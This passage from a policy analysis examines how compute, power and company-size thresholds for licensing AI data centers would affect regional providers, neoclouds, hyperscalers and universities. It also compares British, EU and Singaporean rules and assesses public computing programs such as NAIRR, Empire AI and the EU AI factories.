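But the threshold left a large gap, because a smaller cluster can train the same model by taking longer. At a realistic 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 50,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The operator would have had no duties under the bill, though the developer would still have had its own. A threshold based on the customer's total operations would close this gap and remove the incentive to build a slightly smaller cluster.

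### How a fixed threshold ages

As chips improve, a fixed threshold covers smaller operators. The November 2026 export rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, but only about 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The cost of reaching it falls less sharply, from $23 million with H100s at $30,000 per installed chip to about $15 million with GB300s at about $77,000 each.

The cost of reaching SB 1047's threshold could have fallen much faster because the bill did not specify the precision of the operations it counted. A GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision but about 15 × 10^15 at 4-bit precision. A cluster would need 40,000 GB300s to reach the threshold if 16-bit operations were counted, costing $3.1 billion, about as much as 100,000 H100s. It would need only about 6,700, costing roughly $510 million, if 4-bit operations were counted. TPP avoids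 most of this problem because it takes precision into account.

Even a well-defined threshold, if fixed in computing power, would cover smaller operators as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, a cluster that costs $3 billion today would cost $375 million after six years and $94 million after ten. Computing power that costs $23 million today would cost less than $3 million after six years, which many small hosting companies could afford.

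By contrast, a threshold set in megawatts exempts more computing as chips become more efficient. One megawatt can run roughly 700 H100s, or roughly 500 newer GB300s, which together do the work of 1,900 H100s.

A government could keep the burden off ordinary operators by raising the threshold as chips improve. If it started at 100,000 H100s and doubled every two years, it would reach 800,000 H100-equivalents after six years. A site just under the new threshold would have no duties but could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half at full theoretical speed. A model that is dangerous today will still be dangerous then, and better training methods may let developers build it with fewer operations.

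SB 1047's $100 million cost condition would have automatically adjusted which training runs the law covered as computing prices changed. If a run cost $120 million when the law began and the price of computing later halved, the same run would cost $60 million and fall outside the law. The bill required a state agency to update the threshold number of operations every year from 2027, but provided no such update for the cluster threshold.

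Egan and Heim would have the government review the threshold regularly, lowering it if training became more efficient and possibly raising it if society got better at managing the risks. Legislators may resist delegating that power, however. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers then removed that power.

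The best compromise is probably to set separate thresholds for cheap and expensive duties. Identifying a customer that rents thousands of chips costs little, so the threshold for that duty could stay fixed even as more operators cross it. The threshold for security standards and inspections could rise, but only after the regulator had checked whether models below the new threshold were still safe to exempt.

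### Size rules in Britain, the EU and Singapore

Governments already use size to decide which data centers to regulate, mainly to prevent outages and hacking. TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the British bill of that name covers data centers whose computing equipment has a rated load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner.

The bill reached the House of Lords in June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament.

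The higher threshold for private sites makes sense in a law about outages, because a failure at a private site mostly hurts its owner. It would be a mistake in an AI safety license. Ten megawatts can run roughly 5,000 GB300s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about three months at full theoretical speed. A developer could train a very capable model at its own site and be exempt, while a regional provider a tenth as large had to comply.

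Any fixed size threshold will also miss some small sites that are very important. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment, published in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), that would let the communications regulator, Ofcom, apply the bill's rules to a data center of any size if an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the country. A similar power in an AI licensing system would let a regulator cover a small site that housed a dangerous model. However, small operators and their lenders could no longer be sure that the operators were exempt. Listing the reasons for using the power would reduce that uncertainty.

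The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, generally covers cloud and data-center companies that have at least 50 employees, or whose revenue and assets both exceed €10 million. Authorities can inspect large companies at any time but usually investigate medium-sized ones only after signs of a problem. The directive took effect in 2023, and most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing it into national law.

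A neocloud with 40 employees, €20 million in revenue and €500 million worth of chips would count as medium-sized under these rules, so it would get the lighter supervision until its revenue passed €50 million, which could happen within months. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a further category for companies slightly too big to count as medium-sized, to lower their costs. This would make the increase in supervision more gradual, though a fast-growing neocloud might soon pass that limit too.

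Singapore has gone further by requiring licenses. About two-thirds of its 70 data centers will need one under the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which its parliament passed in October 2026, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The rules cover security, resilience and energy efficiency, so they differ considerably from a license aimed at AI training. But they will provide one of the first chances to see whether operators just above a size limit grow more slowly than those below it.

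Singapore's law lets the regulator fine companies up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10 percent of their turnover in the country, and the percentage gives even a hyperscaler a reason to comply. Operators may also face action if they fail to keep economic promises. If officials consider such promises when choosing among applicants, a company that can promise billions in investment will have an advantage unrelated to security.

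### Making the same duties cheaper

#### More time

Commerce's 2024 draft rule on customer identification would have given companies up to a year to comply. One i2Coalition member expected a smaller company to need at least a year of engineering, which would have left small hosts no time to spare. Britain plans a slower start. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* says the government will bring the duties into force later through secondary legislation and will have to write codes of practice.

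Extra time to comply helps with one-time costs but not with yearly ones. It can protect incumbents if it applies only to existing sites, since a neocloud that opened a site a month after the law passed would have to comply at once. Giving every operator the same period, counted from the day its first site opened, would avoid this.

#### Safe harbors

The i2Coalition proposed specific steps that would guarantee compliance with the draft. A provider could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from a US internet address, gave a US billing address or declared itself American. For foreign companies, two sincere attempts to find out who owned them would be enough. Cheap services aimed at individuals and small businesses would be exempt.

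These steps would be inexpensive, mostly because they involve little checking. For example, anyone can rent a US internet address for a few dollars a month. A stricter safe harbor could rely on checks that others have already done, for instance by accepting payment from a company account at a bank that has verified the company's owners.

The coalition also wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's statement that it was not training a large AI model. This is reasonable for a small operator. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take more than three years at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations, so a false statement could hide only part of a frontier training run. An operator with 100,000 H100s should have to check the statement against its own billing records.

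#### Fees that grow with size

Regulators could base license fees on capacity instead of charging every licensee the same amount. At $20 a year per H100-equivalent, a regional provider with 1,000 would pay $20,000, a neocloud with 100,000 would pay $2 million, and a hyperscaler with 3 million would pay $60 million. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly charges smaller companies less, though it goes by revenue, with lower fees for medical-device companies that have up to $100 million.

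This fee structure would help regional providers more than neoclouds. The neocloud in this example would pay $2 million, 20 times what it would pay under a flat fee of $100,000. The fee structure would also leave the regulator dependent on a few hyperscalers for most of its income, so the legislature would do better to set the regulator's budget itself.

#### Shared identity checks

If fifty hosting companies split the cost of a $1 million identity-checking system equally, each would pay $20,000 plus the cost of connecting to it. A shared system could also detect a customer renting from several of the companies, which no company could do on its own.

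A shared service for checking customers would save small hosts less if they could still be fined when it wrongly approves someone, because cautious hosts would repeat the checks themselves. Storing passports from fifty companies' customers in one place would also attract thieves. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft ran these services, small clouds would have to send their customers' details to competitors.

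### Relying on a larger provider's program

Commerce's draft offered small resellers another way to save money. A reseller could adopt the identification program of the company whose cloud it resold, if that company agreed. The law firm Miller Chevalier's summary, *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024), advised small resellers to consider such agreements.

Using a hyperscaler's compliance program would probably save resellers money but make them more dependent on the hyperscaler, which could refuse, charge for the service or ask to see the reseller's customer list. A reseller that built its sign-up process around Amazon's program would have to rebuild it before moving to CoreWeave. One that bought capacity from several clouds would have to choose one program or run several.

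The option was also open only to pure resellers. A regional provider with its own chips would have had to write its own program, so the cheapest way to comply would have been to sell the chips and rent from a hyperscaler. Granting the i2Coalition's request to extend a provider's exemption to all of its resellers would have strengthened this incentive. If many small clouds sold their chips and rented instead, the hyperscalers' share of the chips might rise while the number of companies hardly changed.

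A law could reduce the danger by requiring large providers to share their programs with every reseller on equal terms and to keep resellers' customer lists away from their own sales staff. It could also let small operators that own chips adopt any approved program, including one run by a trade association. That would lower their costs without tying them to a supplier.

### Why Commerce refused to exempt small firms

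The Bureau of Industry and Security considered excluding small companies from its draft rule but decided that this would defeat the rule's purpose. It argued that a malicious customer could use even a small provider to attack the wider network, and it had already observed that hackers quickly move to new servers when they lose old ones. An exemption would also have been very broad, because about 99 percent of the roughly 1,800 telecommunications resellers the bureau examined had fewer than 500 employees.

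The argument is sound for hacking, since a hacker may need only one cheap server and will look for the host with the weakest identity checks. It is much weaker for frontier training, which needs thousands more chips than a small host has. Exempting small hosts from reporting large training runs would therefore lose little information, but exempting them from identity checks might attract criminals.

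Even the value of identity checks against hackers is in dispute. The i2Coalition cites a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded that such checks would probably not reduce this kind of abuse. If the committee was right, exempting small hosts would do little harm, because the checks would accomplish little even at large ones.

Running a finished model is harder to regulate by operator size than training one. Eight GB300 chips have enough memory to hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model, so someone who had stolen a dangerous model could run a copy at almost any small AI cloud. Egan and Heim's scheme does not cover running models. No practical size threshold would prevent the use of stolen models, so protecting the weights from theft matters more than supervising every company that owns eight chips.

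### Splitting a job among exempt operators

A higher threshold would spare more challengers, but it would also make it much easier for a developer to hide a training run by dividing it among exempt operators. To assemble 150,000 H100s, a developer would need at least 198 sites if each had to have fewer than 760, but only two if the threshold were 100,000.

Although training works best on chips in one place, large companies have already trained models across several data centers. Splitting a run between two sites is therefore a realistic way to evade the rules, but splitting it among 198 is probably too slow and too easy to notice.

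Developers could avoid the rules by dividing a training run among exempt operators. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began making smaller deposits, and Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. A similar law for AI would put the burden on the developer that divides the run and add no duties for exempt operators. It would be more likely to deter an American company with a reputation to lose than a foreign group hiding behind shell companies.

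To catch the second kind of customer, operators would have to share customer data with each other. Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust agencies have said companies may share information about cybersecurity threats, which suggests the agencies might accept this kind of sharing too. Egan and Heim also mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Small operators would need to take part for this to work, but submitting the names of customers that rent more than, say, 500 chips would take very little effort.

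An operator could also divide its own cluster among several buildings to qualify for the lighter duties. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 export rule counts sites that share work and data together, and a domestic licensing rule could do the same.

### Staying small on purpose

A threshold gives companies just below it a reason to stop growing. France used to be the standard example, because many labor duties began at 50 employees and noticeably many companies had slightly fewer. Across the US economy, mid-sized companies spend the largest share of their wage bill on compliance, partly because small ones are exempt.

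The effect of a size threshold on a data-center operator depends on how much the operator wants to grow. Suppose crossing a threshold of 760 H100s would add $500,000 a year in security costs. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour, 80 percent of the time, brings in about $14,000 a year. If a fifth of that is profit, the operator would need about 180 additional chips to cover the new costs. A regional provider just under the threshold would therefore forgo an expansion of 50 chips but not one of 2,000.

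Neoclouds are unlikely to stop growing just to stay below a threshold for heavier duties. Even if crossing a threshold of 100,000 chips added $5 million a year in costs, an operator could cover that with about 1,800 more chips at the same profit per chip, and CoreWeave added nearly 200,000 chips in about a year. Increasing duties in several small steps would still be better than in one large one, because each step would give operators less reason to delay growth. Lawmakers could also prevent a company from dividing itself into exempt subsidiaries. SB 1047 would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately arranged their structure to avoid liability.

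### Tiers that would help neoclouds

Since neoclouds are too large for most exemptions, the design that would help them most ties each duty to the customer's work. One version could look like this:

| What triggers the duty | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| A customer rents more than 1,000 H100-equivalents | Identify the customer and keep records |
| A customer's total use reaches 10^25 operations | Check who owns the customer and notify the regulator |
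| A customer's training run will exceed 10^26 operations, or the site holds the weights of a model that the regulator has listed as dangerous | Hold an operator license, meet a security standard and accept inspections |

A regional provider with 300 H100s would have no duties unless it held the weights of a listed model. A neocloud with 20,000 chips and many ordinary customers would have to make a few identity checks. CoreWeave would need a license, but it could limit the expensive security measures to the buildings that did the most sensitive work. Microsoft would have the same duties as CoreWeave for the same work, including models it trained itself.

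This design would not remove the cost of entering the frontier market, because a new neocloud would have to pay for strong security before its first frontier customer paid any rent. The regulator could make that spending easier to finance by approving the security plan before construction. Lenders would then know that the site could get a license if the company built it as planned.

How often an operator needs permission may matter as much as the thresholds. CoreWeave opened 22 data centers in about a year. If the license covered the company rather than each site, it could get one approval and then notify the regulator of each new site, which inspectors would visit after it opened. A month's delay would cost a neocloud with $1 billion in revenue $25 million, so avoiding one would save it more than safe harbors and shared identity checks combined.

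Losing a company-wide license would close all of a smaller operator's sites at once. Lenders already worried about a neocloud's debt might charge more for that risk. The law could reduce the risk by letting the regulator suspend one building at a time and revoke the whole license only if a company had repeatedly deceived inspectors.

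## Universities and public computing

A license aimed at frontier training would cover almost no university today. The largest campus machine in the United States has about a tenth of the computing power at which the main US data-center proposals would start to apply. However, a customer-identification rule with no minimum size could cover a university with a single rack of chips. Public computing programs could protect some researchers from higher prices, but they are too small to compete with the hyperscalers, and so far they have brought little business to smaller clouds.

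### Universities that run their own clusters

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 draft rule on customer identification did not mention campus clusters, but its broad definitions counted "complimentary" computing as a cloud service. A university therefore could not have avoided the rule just by charging nothing.

Whether an ordinary campus cluster qualified would have depended on how much control its users had. The draft covered services that let customers run software of their choice, and added that customers typically control the operating system. On most campus clusters, researchers install their own programs but university staff manage the operating system. A university that lets researchers set up virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, would have had a much weaker case for exclusion.

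The draft defined a "U.S. person" to include anyone located in the United States, so a Chinese doctoral student in Austin would not have been a foreign customer. The student might have become one by logging in from home in China over the summer. A German colleague working from Munich would have been a foreign customer from the start. The university would have had to verify the colleague's identity and keep the records for two years after the account was last used. It would also have had to ask how the colleague was paying, even though the account was free.

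The checks themselves would be cheap for a large center. More than 125,000 academic researchers and students have used the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), at the University of Texas at Austin, since 2001, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). That is about 5,000 a year. Checking that many new users at the official price of $39 each would cost $195,000. By comparison, the center's newest facility is an investment of more than $400 million.

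A department with 50 H100s, worth about $1.5 million installed, would be worse off. In the bureau's high case, its fixed cost would be about $54,500 a year, or 3.6 percent of the hardware's price. The department might reasonably respond by closing the cluster to outsiders, and collaborators at poorer institutions would lose access.

### Universities that rent computing

Universities also buy computing from commercial clouds. Amazon would have had little to check when a US university opened an account, because the customer was an American organization. But the draft defined a reseller as someone who offers cloud capacity to a third party, and did not require payment. A university that gave a partner laboratory in Munich part of its Amazon capacity might therefore have needed its own identification program.

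Small resellers could have adopted their supplier's program only if they did nothing except resell, so a university that also offered outsiders time on its own cluster might not have qualified.

A joint project can have a professor at one university, students at two others and a guest researcher abroad. The cluster's operator may never meet most of them. Universities already accept each other's logins for many shared services, so the cheapest solution would be to let each one vouch for its own staff and students. The operator would then have to check only people without a university to vouch for them. Egan and Heim's approach would avoid nearly all of these checks, because it exempts customers who use far less computing than a frontier developer.

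### What universities have told regulators

There is little sign that universities saw the 2024 draft as a rule about them. AUECO, an association of university export-control officers, lists its comments on federal rules since 2010, and none is about the draft. Individual universities may still have been among the nearly 500 commenters.

Two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did comment, though as policy analysts and not on behalf of campus computing centers. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) supported customer identification and asked the bureau to keep its cost to providers low. They wanted the bureau to postpone reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules.

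Universities have been much more vocal about rules that depend on nationality. In 2010 AUECO opposed a new section of a visa form that would have required an export review for every H-1B work visa applicant, arguing that the information fell under another agency's jurisdiction. COGR, an association of research institutions, has objected to possible special licenses for sharing quantum technology with foreign researchers. US law can treat such sharing as an export even inside a campus laboratory. In 2025 COGR, AAU and a third university association raised concerns about an export rule that extended restrictions on listed foreign organizations to their affiliates. To comply with such a rule, a university would have to trace a partner's ownership.

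In 2015 AUECO also warned that a federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information would increase the regulatory burden on academic institutions. These comments suggest that universities would accept a license based on the amount of computing more readily than one based on users' citizenship.

### Whether any campus cluster would need a license

The best candidate is Horizon, TACC's new supercomputer. Its 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips were operational by July 2026, and its conventional processors are due by early 2027. UT Austin said in *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) that it had more AI computing power than anyone else in academia.

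At 16-bit precision, a Blackwell chip does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s, so Horizon is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s.

| Threshold | Where Horizon stands |
|---|---|
| 10^20 operations per second, at 16-bit precision | About 10% of the threshold |
| The same threshold, at 4-bit precision | Up to 80% |
| 10^26 operations in one training run | The whole machine for almost ten months, at 40% of theoretical speed |
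| 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) | About 13 times the threshold |

The 4-bit figure comes from NVIDIA, which advertises up to 80 exaflops for Horizon, or 8 × 10^19 operations per second. Under a law that did not specify precision, 1,000 more chips would have brought Horizon, a public science machine, to the threshold. The bureau's September 2024 reporting proposal also set a minimum connection speed of 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, and Horizon already meets that condition.

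The last row of the table is hypothetical, because the November 2026 export rule applies to overseas sites and counts only computing sold to certain customers. But if Congress used the rule's threshold for a domestic license, Horizon would need a license, and a few smaller university systems might too.

A rule based on electric power would raise a different problem, which is how to classify a university's outside users. If each of Horizon's AI chips drew as much power as one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, together they would draw up to about 8 megawatts. Britain's cyber bill covers sites of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. A system like Horizon in Britain would have to comply only if scientists from other universities counted as customers.

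It is also unclear who the operator would be. TACC chose Sabey Data Centers, a commercial company, to house Horizon at Sabey's site in Round Rock, near Austin (TACC, 2024). Sabey provides the building, and the university's staff run the computer. Meeting a security standard would depend on Sabey for locks and guards and on the university for user accounts. The simplest answer would be to license whoever controls the chips and let the license rely on an inspection of the landlord's building. Several universities in one building could then share most of the cost of physical security.

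### The public programs in late 2026

Public compute is computing power that a government owns or pays for and allocates to researchers, public bodies or small firms. Five programs come up most often in this debate.

| Program | Who runs it | Funding | AI chips in service | Who may use it | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), US | National Science Foundation | $35 million over five years for operations | Borrowed from partners | Researchers, educators and students | Federal and university centers, and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft |
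| CalCompute, California | Probably the University of California | Not funded as of May 2026 | None | Not yet settled | None yet |
| Empire AI, New York | Ten universities and research institutions | More than $500 million | 480, or about 900 H100-equivalents | Members' researchers | Nvidia |
| AI factories, EU | EuroHPC, an EU body, with host countries | About €7 billion for 2021–2027, including other supercomputing | About 24,000 H100-equivalents at the largest site | Researchers, startups and small companies | Mostly Nvidia and AMD chips |
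| AI Research Resource, UK | The government, with host universities | £300 million | About 5,400 H100-equivalents at the largest site | Researchers and some small companies | Nvidia and Intel chips |

#### The US national program

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 to match researchers with computers that others own. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated the initial contributions at about 5,000 H100-equivalents. Summit, an aging government supercomputer due to retire in October 2024, supplied 87.5 percent of that, and without it about 625 would have been left. The computing time set aside for AI projects was about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 3 percent of the 10^26 threshold at which several proposals would begin to regulate a model.

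More partners joined later. By the summer of 2026, the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing and other resources (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That September, the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations center with TACC. The award pays for coordination and support, not infrastructure, according to Grant Exec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. TACC expects its own facility, which includes Horizon, to supply computing for NAIRR users with large projects.

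Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot had been set to expire in January 2026. The NSF requested proposals to run the new center in September 2025 and announced the winner a year later. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop.

In August 2026 the NSF also started a $100 million program of state and regional hubs (NSF, 2026). Universities had asked for something similar. Internet2, which runs a high-speed network for American universities, published a request to the White House for AI computing spread across regional sites (Internet2, 2026). Under such a plan, each site would stay well below a frontier threshold but would need its own locks, staff and monitoring.

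#### New York and California

Empire AI opened its first system, Alpha, in October 2024 with money from the Simons Foundation. RPI's *Empire AI* lists Alpha's GPUs as 144 H100s and 48 similar H200s. The second system, Beta, has 288 newer B200s, according to UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta*, and cost $40 million.

SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) calls Beta the country's most powerful academic research computer. Horizon has 14 times as many chips of the same generation, but in July it was not yet broadly open to researchers.

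New York has committed up to $340 million to Empire AI, according to Central New York Business Journal, and most of the computing that the project's total budget will fund has yet to be delivered. Columbia University's *Empire AI* dates the award for Beta to January 2025, 19 months before the system was fully online, and lists the full third system, Gamma, as expected in the first half of 2028. Nvidia's chip generations have been about two years apart, so a public cluster that takes 19 months to arrive can be nearly outdated when it opens.

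California's SB 53 calls for CalCompute, a public cloud with its own hardware and staff, preferably within the University of California, but little of it exists yet. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the program, was still seeking that money in May 2026. Without the money, the state cannot appoint the 14 members of the body due to deliver a plan by January 1, 2027.

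#### Europe

The EU's AI factories are existing or planned public supercomputers, with staff who help companies and scientists use them. The UC CalCompute Coalition counts 15 planned by 2026, with free access for researchers. The largest machine in the network, JUPITER, opened in 2025 at a German research center in Jülich with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Its computing power is a quarter of the threshold at which SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have regulated a cluster.

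The European Commission's planned gigafactories would be much bigger. In 2025 the Commission proposed to raise €20 billion for up to five of them, each with about 100,000 of the newest AI chips, and to share the cost with private investors. They would be the first public or partly public sites that would clearly need a frontier license.

Britain's AI Research Resource is built around Isambard-AI, which opened fully at the University of Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. A smaller machine at Cambridge uses Intel chips. The government has promised to expand the program twentyfold by 2030.

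#### Compared with a frontier site

Horizon, Empire AI, JUPITER and Isambard-AI together have about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A one-gigawatt site can hold around 500,000 GB300s, 125 times as many chips as Horizon has. If the EU builds all five gigafactories as planned, they will together have about as many chips as one such site.

### Whether public computing could replace lost access

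If a license raised the price of rented chips by 2 percent, a university laboratory that spends $1 million a year on them would need a grant of $20,000 a year to make up the difference. A government could therefore compensate researchers cheaply, without buying any chips.

Losing a supplier is harder to fix. If a regional provider closed or stopped renting out AI chips, its academic customers could apply for public computing, but they would have to wait. When Empire AI's Beta system came online, more than 300 projects were queued for its 288 chips. Horizon will be far larger, but astronomers, earthquake scientists and chemists will also use it.

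Startups would have even less protection in the United States. NAIRR serves researchers, educators and students, and Empire AI serves its members, so a small company that lost its cheap cloud provider would generally not qualify for either. European programs admit startups and would be a better substitute, but they allocate computing by project, and a company that sells a service to the public needs it every day for years.

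The claim is most convincing for academic work that needs a few dozen chips for a few months. Public programs already support hundreds of such projects, and with a modest expansion they could probably take on the university customers of a few failed regional providers. But public programs would then be replacing commercial providers that had closed, so the hyperscalers' share of the commercial market could still rise.

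### Whether it could create a rival to the hyperscalers

A rival to Amazon, Microsoft and Google would need permission to sell to their customers and enough chips to win them over. None of the American programs has either. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3 billion, around six times Empire AI's total funding. CoreWeave expects to spend at least $37 billion in 2026, most of it borrowed against contracts that a research program doesn't have.

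CalCompute's design is the closest to a public cloud, since the UC CalCompute Coalition says the law requires a "fully owned and hosted" platform. If California gave it $500 million, it could buy about 17,000 H100s at $30,000 each, enough to be very useful for academic research. It would still be a small competitor, and it would depend on the state budget for new money to replace its chips every few years.

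The gigafactories could compete more seriously with the hyperscalers because private partners could sell part of the sites' capacity. Whether this would weaken the hyperscalers depends on who the partners are. A European cloud company that ran a site with 100,000 chips would be a real competitor in its region, but a site that leased most of its chips to Microsoft would mainly add to Microsoft's capacity.

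Even a small public program can influence the market somewhat by showing what computing costs. If CalCompute published its cost per chip-hour, a regulator enforcing equal-access rules could compare that figure with Amazon's prices.

### Whether public contracts could support smaller clouds

NAIRR has more than 25 private-sector partners, according to its NSF page. One of them, Voltage Park, described itself in 2025 as the program's only neocloud. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the company says it is contributing one million hours of H100 time, enough to run about 114 chips for a year. At $2 an hour, that would be worth $2 million.

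Donated computing can also strengthen the largest suppliers. A graduate student who learns to train models on Microsoft's cloud, using Microsoft's credits, may well choose it again when starting a company.

When public programs do spend money, they mostly buy equipment. Horizon's servers come from Dell and its chips from Nvidia, and Sabey provides its building. This spending goes to neither hyperscalers nor neoclouds, and a laboratory with free computing time on Horizon has less reason to rent from a neocloud such as CoreWeave.

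The new NSF hubs could work differently if they rented some of their computing. A typical award will be between $4 million and $12 million over five years, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs*, so the program's $100 million would pay for eight to 25 hubs. That is $20 million a year for the whole program, about what CoreWeave currently takes in as revenue in half a day. No plausible expansion of the program would keep a large neocloud in business.

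A hub's spending could matter more to a regional provider. If one hub spent its entire $12 million over five years with a provider that has $10 million in yearly revenue, the contract would add $2.4 million a year, or 24 percent. At a 20 percent profit margin, the provider would earn $480,000 a year from it, more than twice the $226,500 that customer identification might cost, based on the i2Coalition's set-up figure. A five-year commitment could also help the provider get a loan, much as Microsoft's contracts helped CoreWeave.

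Public spending on university computing might not help smaller operators if contracts are awarded in the usual way. A university that asks for the lowest price and a long list of security certificates will often end up with a hyperscaler. The government could reserve a share of the money for smaller operators, as it already does in other kinds of federal purchasing, or accept an operator license in place of separate security reviews. The second option would give small providers something in return for the cost of getting licensed.

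Reserved contracts can keep an inefficient company in business, and at the NSF's current budget they would help at most a couple of dozen providers. They are a reasonable way to offset a burden the government created, but only for regional providers near research universities, and only while the money lasts.

### Whether a public operator should need the same license

There is a case for exempting universities from licensing. Their clusters are small, and they have no shareholders pressing them to beat competitors. They also often release their models for anyone to download, which makes protecting those weights from theft pointless.

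University chips can train a dangerous model just as company chips can, and exempting universities would create ways around the license. An AI developer could sponsor a laboratory and train its model on the university's exempt machine. Campus systems are also built to be open. Columbia tells its researchers that Empire AI is not certified to hold sensitive data such as clinical records. That limit is sensible for a shared research computer, and it suggests that a frontier model's weights should not be stored there either.

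An exemption could also harm the small companies that lighter duties are meant to protect. If a public cloud rented chips to startups and had no compliance costs, it could undercut a regional provider that spent 1 or 2 percent of its revenue on compliance.

American nuclear regulation is a possible model for licensing university data centers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses research reactors at universities, including one at the University of Texas at Austin, and the law requires it to regulate them no more than safety and security demand. Universities still need a license, but its conditions are suited to a small reactor.

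Basing license duties on the work done would have much the same effect in computing. A license that began at a training run of 10^26 operations, or at a site holding the weights of a listed model, would not apply to Horizon unless someone reserved the entire machine for most of a year, so no special exemption would be needed. A gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s could complete such a run in under two weeks at 40 percent of theoretical speed, and it should need the same license as a commercial site.

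Enforcement would be more awkward, because a government that has spent billions on a gigafactory and promised its computing to local companies would be reluctant to shut it down. The regulator would need to be independent of the agency that paid for the site, and outside inspectors should be able to publish what they find. Otherwise the public operator could be as protected from suspension as critics expect the hyperscalers to be.
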